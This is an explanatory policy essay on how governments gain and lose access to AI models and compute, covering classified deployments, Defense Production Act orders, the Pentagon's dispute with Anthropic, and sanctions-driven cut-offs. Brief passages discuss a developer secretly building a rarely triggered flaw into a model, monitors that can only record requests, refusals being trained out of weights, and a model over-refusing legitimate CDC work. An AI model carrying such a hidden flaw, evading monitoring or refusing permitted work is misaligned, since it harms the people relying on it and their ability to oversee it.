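The shortage affects weapons makers too. The head of the American aerospace industry's trade association complains that AI companies are taking the workers, land and energy his members need, according to The Insider's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Memory makers are also moving production away from the older chips that military equipment uses.

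### Models on classified networks

An agency can't put secret documents into an ordinary chatbot, because the provider could read them. Instead, the developer or a cloud company copies the model's weights onto servers inside a classified network. Amazon and Microsoft, among others, run separate data centres for classified work. In 2024 Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 on a network with no connection to the internet.

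Staff with security clearances load the weights and run the model. Prompts, answers and usage records stay inside the network, and each new version of the model has to go through the same controlled transfer.

This arrangement weakens the developer's control. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, but on a classified network the developer normally can't read prompts, spot suspicious patterns or close accounts remotely. If a cloud company's cleared staff operate the machines, the contract can still require them to run filters or stop the service. If the government runs the model on its own servers, the developer can withhold updates and technical help, but the installed copy keeps working.

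Refusals that the developer trained into a model stay in its weights, although someone who holds the weights may be able to train them out.

The government has good reason to want this independence, because a supplier with a remote off switch could stop a military system in the middle of an operation. The developer's worry is also reasonable, since it has promised the public certain limits and can't check whether the government observes them. An auditor with a security clearance could check without having an off switch, but the government would have to give the auditor access.

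### Public machines

The United States, Europe and China all have public compute programmes, though they differ so much that their sizes are hard to compare.

| Programme | Size | Who operates it | Who gets time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genesis Mission, United States | Uses national laboratory machines, including two planned at Argonne with 110,000 Nvidia chips in total | The Energy Department and its laboratories, with companies | Researchers on projects that fit the mission |
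| AI factories, European Union | 19 sites selected by October 2025 | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and member states, with national hosts | Applicants, with an emphasis on start-ups and small firms |
| National computing network, China | 8 regional hubs, within a national total of 788 exaflops in mid-2025 | State telecoms companies, cloud firms and local governments | Mostly paying customers, some with local subsidies |

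China's total of about 788 exaflops equals about 788,000 H100s, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). But the total includes private companies' machines, and the state can't simply assign all of them to its own projects.

The Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, may also receive donated compute. Antena 3, citing Politico, reports that a new company, National Compute, plans to give the mission $100 million in credits for computing time. That would rent about 4,600 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each. National Compute pools capacity from several providers. It has 750 megawatts so far and aims for 2 gigawatts by 2030.

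The donation would help researchers whom big providers often neglect in favour of long contracts with the largest AI laboratories. It would also introduce National Compute, which wants government customers, to many potential ones. The company is offering every public-sector user another $100 in credits, enough for 40 hours on one chip. The credits would not add to the hardware the government owns.

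Europe's AI factories ration computing time by the size of the project. Newcomers can request up to 5,000 GPU hours, and a faster process covers requests up to 50,000. Larger projects need a fuller application. The start-up mentioned earlier that wanted 120 GPUs for two months would need 172,800 GPU hours (120 GPUs × 24 hours × 60 days), over three times the limit for the faster process. The factories are therefore better suited to small firms that adapt existing models than to firms that train large ones. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

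China's programme mainly influences where data centres are built. Since 2022, planners have steered new ones towards eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity, and tried to link the hubs to customers in the east. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, wanted the hubs to have at least 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. This steering gives the state more influence over compute that private customers pay for than the American or European programme does.

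### Access as a condition

A government can also get access in exchange for money or consent. Under EuroHPC's rules, the EU's share of a supercomputer's time is proportional to what it paid towards the machine, and the host country can't take that share back for its own users.

The compute that Anthropic promised the government when it got Fable 5 back is a less clear example. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not mention the compute in his letter lifting the controls, so Anthropic may have volunteered it. There is no well-documented case of an American data centre having to give the government compute in return for a permit.

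### How a rated order works

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private companies for the sake of national defence. Its most common tool is the rated order, an ordinary purchase order with a priority rating attached. It works like this:

1. An authorised agency sends the order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the Act's regulations.
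2. The supplier accepts or rejects it within 10 or 15 working days, depending on the rating. It normally has to accept an order for something it already sells.
3. If it can't serve everyone on time, it delays customers whose orders have no rating.
4. It puts the same rating on the orders it needs to place with its own suppliers, so they also do this work first.

The government still pays for what it orders under the Defense Production Act. According to Rozenshtein, a supplier may refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item or service the supplier doesn't provide, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Act also protects a company from damages when obeying an order makes it break another contract, much as Russia's 2026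 law protects phone companies that obey the FSB.

Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software and IT services. Such an order for a hosted model would put the government's requests at the front of the API queue, but the government would get the same model as everybody else.

### Could the Act make a cloud company reassign chips?

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 H100s. Private customers have contracts for 9,500 of them, and an agency places a rated order for 2,000. The company can supply the 500 free chips but has to take the other 1,500 from customers without rated orders, and it would decide whose work to interrupt.

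The Act's allocation power goes further, because it lets the president decide how a whole market distributes something. He could, for example, order every large provider to keep 20% of its chips for defence work. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. But James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that the government has barely used it since.

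The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes two findings the president must make. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Defense Production Act requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution, so they matter more for rationing chips nationally than for a single purchase.

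The argument for a rated order on GPU time looks strong to me, because cloud companies already sell that service and the order would change only who gets it first. A shortage would also make it easier for the president to make the findings needed to ration GPU time more widely.

Such orders face practical objections, however. A commercial data centre may not be secure enough for secret work, and its owner could say it doesn't offer classified hosting. Interrupting a training run on thousands of chips could also cost the displaced customer far more than the agency gains. If providers expected such orders often, they might build more of their capacity abroad.

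The Washington Post reported that in November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered using the Act to press Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang. The Act doesn't let a president choose a chief executive, but an official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* said the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would have reduced its profitable sales.

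The report relies on three anonymous sources. A Pentagon official, also anonymous, said the conversations never happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Someone familiar with the board's thinking said its members had not seen the discussions as a threat.

### Could it make a developer change its rules or its model?

A developer's contract may forbid certain uses, such as autonomous weapons. The government could argue that it is asking for the same product, with the same weights, and changing only the conditions of sale. The allocation power helps this argument because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

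The developer could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. It could also point out that the regulations let a supplier turn away a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

Forced retraining is harder to justify because removing a model's trained refusals takes new engineering work, and the result looks much more like a new product. Some agencies have claimed that the Act can force companies to accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker responds that Congress didn't write so large a power clearly into the law, as it should have. The Supreme Court has also become more sceptical of officials who claim vast economic powers from ambiguous wording, as when it struck down the core of Trump's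 emergency tariffs.

The government has some arguments on its side. The Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could describe retraining. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the Act to have General Motors make ventilators, which the company did not normally sell. But General Motors was already preparing to make them, so the case is weak evidence of how the Act would apply to a company that objects. A developer's sales could also weaken its position. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced special models for national security customers that refused less often when handling classified material. A developer that already adapts its models for the government can't easily say it never performs such a service, though it could still say it has never removed a particular safeguard.

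A court might look to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI relied on a general procedural law, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly lets the government compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position today. The developer could also argue that training decisions are speech, but American courts have not settled that question.

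The Act seems strong enough to give the government priority for existing services, but it seems an uncertain basis for rewriting terms of use and a weak one for ordering a different model. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards, then apparently dropped the threat for another measure. In March, the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) called the threat probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

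The threat can work even if the legal theory is doubtful. A company that received an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, since disobedience risks prosecution. Baker observes that having a power available sometimes gives a government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without using it.

### The reporting requirement of 2023–24

The Biden administration used a milder part of the Act, its power to collect information. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their training of very large models, the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the White House adviser Ben Buchanan says the government wanted to know that AI systems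 were safe before their release. The companies did not yet have to meet a common testing standard.

These powers let the government collect information about models but did not give it the right to use them. Republicans nevertheless called the requirement overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Government lawyers can still cite the order as a precedent for applying the Act to AI.

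### Renewal

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, would move their expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap budget became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept that clause, the powers will lapse unless Congress renews them by December 11, as they did for a time in late 2025.

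A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Defense Production Act to 2031 but limit priority and allocation orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit might not restrain a determined president much, because he can declare a national emergency. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have already turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

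### Seizure

The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that, without authority from Congress, President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A president who wanted to take over a data centre would therefore need another statute, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owner.

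Taking a model would be physically easier than taking a steel mill, because officials could copy the weights onto a few drives and leave the developer with its own copy. They would still need chips to run the model and engineers who understood it. Without the developer's help, their copy might fall behind rival models within months.

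## Can an AI supplier refuse the government's terms of use?

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions. Within days it instead tried to shut the company out of federal business. Anthropic never accepted the terms, so a supplier can refuse, but two courts have disagreed about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

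### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon didn't seem to regard these limits as a danger, since it vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance.

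In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons without human control, an objection that could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans much until Congress changed the law.

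### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 pm that Friday to agree. If he didn't, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might instead use the Defense Production Act. The next day the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude, according to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*. Mint also relays a senior official's promise to make Anthropic "pay a price". Amodei publicly refused on February 26, though he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

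On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

That last sentence was probably the greatest danger to Anthropic. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute and also runs data centres for classified government work, so, read literally, the sentence would have forced Amazon to give up one or the other. Amazon, Microsoft and Google said they would keep offering Claude to commercial customers outside Pentagon work, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the boycott.

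Anthropic received the formal letters on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said "we are very close here". The two sides did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two statutes, two courts

A supply-chain-risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier that might, for example, plant malicious code in government systems. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic says the government had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

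The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws at once.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A defence provision that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it guards against | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What it protects | The military's national security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
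| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Anthropic couldn't combine the cases, because challenges under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The older law bars courts from reviewing actions "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of a designation. Lawfare argued that those words might cover only the decision to keep information secret. The government eventually filed its entire record publicly, and Lin reviewed the designation.

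On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. The United States was then at war with Iran.

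The courts could reach different results partly because the two laws are worded differently. Lin relied on the word "adversary", but the 2018 law does not require the government to show that the supplier is one. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed a narrower measure, which concerned only Pentagon procurement. Lin also had to rule on a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies.

But Anthropic made free-speech and due-process claims in both courts. It won them in one and lost them in the other, and the wording of a statute can't explain that difference. The courts also seem to have disagreed about how much evidence a defence secretary needs before judges should trust his view of a risk.

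### What Lin decided

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The best evidence of motive was the Pentagon's four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

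The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The timing seems a little less decisive to me than to her. Hegseth's policy changed in January, so even a quiet refusal would probably have ended the relationship. But the Pentagon could have ended it by cancelling a contract, and the complaints about the press in the memorandum are hard to reconcile with the government's claim.

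Lin also considered a test that gives the government more leeway when it reacts to the speech of its own employees and contractors. She held that the test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond managing a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did.

A company has a due process right to be considered for government work on the same terms as others. Lin ruled that the Pentagon therefore had to show Anthropic its unclassified evidence and let it respond before designating it a security risk, unless there was an emergency. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin relied partly on a decision that the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". An emergency also seems unlikely, since the department planned to keep using Claude for six months.

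**Administrative law.** Section 3252 covers sabotage and subversion, and Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms is neither. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives, not even the obvious one of no longer buying Claude.

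Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She ruled against eight other agencies that had ended their use of Claude, including the Treasury and the State Department, but in favour of several whose actions were not final, according to another MeriTalk report.

### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under either the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label.

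Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, so the summary presumably omits the word "not". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that she had called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

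At the same hearing, Katsas and the third judge, Neomi Rao, raised the problem that an AI model is an unpredictable "black box". Lin had also considered this, and noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals' models. The Pentagon's best answer is that trust in a supplier matters more when the buyer can't fully inspect the product. That is a reasonable principle for choosing suppliers, but it needs some limit, because otherwise an official could call any company untrustworthy after an argument.

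### Could Anthropic disable Claude in a war?

Michael claimed in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable its technology or change how the model behaves during a military operation. If that were possible, it would be a strong reason to remove Claude at once.

Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot interfere with a model on the Pentagon's systems. It has little access to the model there, as is usual for developers on classified networks. A monitoring tool records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot slip a change into an update, because it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and outside cloud companies then test the new model before the department approves it. By the summer, the government no longer defended the claim that Anthropic could interfere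 during an operation.

The two exceptions were purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the software would still have worked, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have known. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander in the middle of an attack would have good reason to object to that, but could use Claude without calling and risk only a breach of contract.

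Refusals trained into the model are a more realistic danger. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon couldn't accept a company whose policy preferences were "baked into the model". Testing on realistic tasks should reveal most such refusals before anyone depends on the model, though probably not all.

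The government also argued that Anthropic might deliberately sabotage a future model by secretly building a flaw into it. Tests can cover only a sample of the situations a model will encounter, so they can't rule out a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. Lin answered that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could attempt something similar, and that the department had no evidence that Anthropic would. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it could keep the old one while it investigated.

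### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic control of the military. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither can remove Amodei. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also vague, so somebody has to decide whether a particular operation counts. If suppliers decide, the limits on the armed forces will depend on which company made the software. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes a Pentagon official who said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

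Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) makes a more measured version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then don't know what they can rely on.

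Anthropic can reply that it claimed only the right to decide what it sells, not what the military does. Its engineers know how Claude fails, and a manufacturer ought to be able to refuse to sell its product for a use it thinks unsafe. The department remained free to buy a different model. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what it means, and a court may never see a secret programme.

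I find the Pentagon's argument persuasive as a reason not to buy Claude. An army should not rely on a tool whose terms of use it can't accept, and Amodei seems to have agreed, since he offered to help with the transition. The argument is much less persuasive as a reason for the boycott, or for making the Treasury stop using Claude.

Lin saw a contradiction in threatening to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then calling it a threat. I think this is a little unfair to the Pentagon, because dependence on a supplier is most dangerous when its product is essential. In February Claude was reportedly the only AI model running inside the military's classified systems. Later events support her view better. By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it, which officials who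 really feared sabotage would have been very unlikely to do.

### The terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers and that they had never raised such concerns. xAI had already signed up, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the break with Anthropic. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other companies on the use of their models in classified systems, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's summary for the Congressional Research Service.

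Hegseth's January order suggests that these agreements contain an "any lawful use" clause, but a company can accept such a clause and still build in technical safeguards. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on such a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", though he had just lost the customer to OpenAI and was not a neutral judge. How much protection such a layer gives depends on whether it can block requests or only record them, and on who can read the records. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, has a monitor that only records requests, and Anthropic cannot read the records.

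The rivals' staff were less united than their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic in their personal capacities.

Competition weakened Anthropic's position. If every leading developer had kept the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to use the Defense Production Act to compel a developer. Because others were willing to sign, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the uses it objected to, but the Pentagon could still use other developers' models for them.

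### Effects on contractors and on Anthropic

Some defence contractors stopped using Claude after February 27, while others waited for the courts to rule. Outside defence, one partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members were cancelling contracts and didn't know what to do about products that Claude had helped to make.

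Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The direct loss was much smaller, since its two-year Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic reported in February.

By May Anthropic put that rate at more than $47 billion. Harris and Cho conclude from figures like these that the government's actions might not have a significant financial effect. Lin gave such figures little weight because her injunction had blocked the widest measures since March. Both points seem right to me. The narrower section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout that growth, so it appears to have done limited damage to the company as a whole. The boycott was never in force long enough for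 anyone to measure its effect.

The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on February 28, and some people reportedly deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. A smaller supplier that sold mainly to the government could not count on the public to replace that business.

### What the Pentagon may still do

Lin's ruling permanently blocks the section 3252 designation and the boycott, but it doesn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on defence contracts. Michael could therefore say in early September, a few days after losing in California, that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official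 says*).

A contractor may use Claude for non-military work but might still hesitate, because the Pentagon has wide discretion over whom it hires. Lin pointed out that the department could have enforced the boycott by quietly denying contracts to companies that ignored it. A company that lost a contract this way would find it very hard to prove why.

The litigation has also taken longer than the removal, and even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the department's networks. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google. The deadline for removing Anthropic's software was September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit's decision.

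Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. The two outcomes could eventually bring the dispute to the Supreme Court. Unless a higher court has stepped in since, as of December 2026 Anthropic can refuse the Pentagon's terms and sell to everyone else, including other federal agencies, while the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

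## What happens when the provider answers to another state?

The Pentagon and Anthropic were at least arguing under the same country's laws and in its courts. A hospital in Leeds that relies on an American provider is in a weaker position. The US government can cut off the hospital's access through an order to the provider or a law the provider has to obey, and the hospital may find out only when its staff can't log in.

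Three kinds of law matter most. Sanctions forbid companies from serving a named person or organisation. Export rules can require companies to get a licence before supplying foreigners, which is how Fable 5 went offline. Disclosure laws require a provider to hand over its customers' data.

### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft argued that a US warrant had no force in Ireland, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad.

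American officials still need a warrant to get the contents of messages. A provider can ask a judge to cancel the demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure might break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, as Britain does. The Act does not require providers to decrypt anything.

The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that the Act covers data stored in Britain with Microsoft and Amazon, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. In June 2025, one of Microsoft's French executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had never happened.

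### The prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), on February 6, 2025. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

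Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. The heise online article *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* also quotes a spokesperson who referred to a process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be true, because the court could have kept its service while Khan lost his. It is not clear from either statement who closed the account, and the court declined to comment.

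Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, was clearer when he told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The request weakens the company's most direct claim that the court made the choice, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft did.

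Whoever closed the account, the sanctions were almost certainly the reason. Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly since concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so each customer must decide whether a sanctioned employee may use it. This theory would shift the legal risk to the customer, but American officials might not accept it.

### Nayara Energy

A provider can give effect to the law of a state other than its own. On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49.13%. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. By July 28, Microsoft, an American company, had suspended its services to Nayara in India.

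Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to tools for which it held "fully paid-up licences", as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. It accused Microsoft of acting solely on its own reading of the sanctions. There is no public sign that a European official ordered the suspension. Sanctions usually work without individual orders, because a company that does business in the EU has to judge for itself what they forbid. A cautious company will tend to cut off more than the sanctions require, since its lawyers worry more about a fine in Europe than about a refinery losing its email.

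Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court issued notice on July 28, and Microsoft restored email, Teams and other services on July 30, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). Microsoft said it was still in discussions with the EU. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and allowed Nayara to return if it recurred. As with Legion's lawsuit over Fable 5, service returned before a judge had to decide whether the provider was entitled to stop it.

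The episode shows that a customer's own courts can help when the provider has a business to protect in that country. The courts could do less about the sanctions' other effects. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery had to cut production because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts.

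### Cut-offs that no government ordered

Providers also cut off services for their own reasons. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls recorded through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and on September 25 the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

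Microsoft reached this decision without reading the customer's files. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* says that investigators examined only the company's own records, such as accounts and emails. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith admits that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get. The cut-off may have achieved little, since Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes press reports that the Israelis planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

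Anthropic went further the same month by excluding customers based on who owns them. It already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. A Singapore start-up 51% owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its customers were in Singapore. Anthropic also doesn't serve Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

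Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that the companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models. No public government order required the policy. Like the American rule on rented compute, it takes a customer's parent company into account, but Anthropic adopted it more than a year before that rule. The start-up in Singapore can't ask a court to strike down the policy as an abuse of government power, as it could with an American law.

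SpaceX's decisions over Starlink in Ukraine are harder to classify. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk claimed that he had engineers switch coverage off as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet, but Isaacson later corrected this because coverage there was already off. Musk said he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, but he also said that American sanctions prevented him from providing the service without government permission. If both reasons are true, the refusal was partly his own choice and partly an effect of US law.

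Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink service shut off in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a counter-offensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2026 the company worked with Ukraine to limit service there to a whitelist of registered terminals, which blocked the unregistered ones that Russian units had been using.

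### Reactions to the loss of Fable 5

The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected America's allies as much as its rivals. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington's answer was "zero chance" when Britain asked for an exemption.

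The immediate damage was small. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, notes Key (2026) in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. She worries more that repeated cut-offs would leave British firms that build on American models a step behind their American competitors. The British government seems to share the concern. In August it was urgently working out what losing access to new models would cost the economy, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*.

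Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took some comfort that Anthropic could not block foreigners without also blocking Americans. But allies would lose that protection if AI companies started checking nationality.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to look for software that calls the models through an API, especially if it switches to the newest model automatically. Automatic switching could have made a company dependent on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

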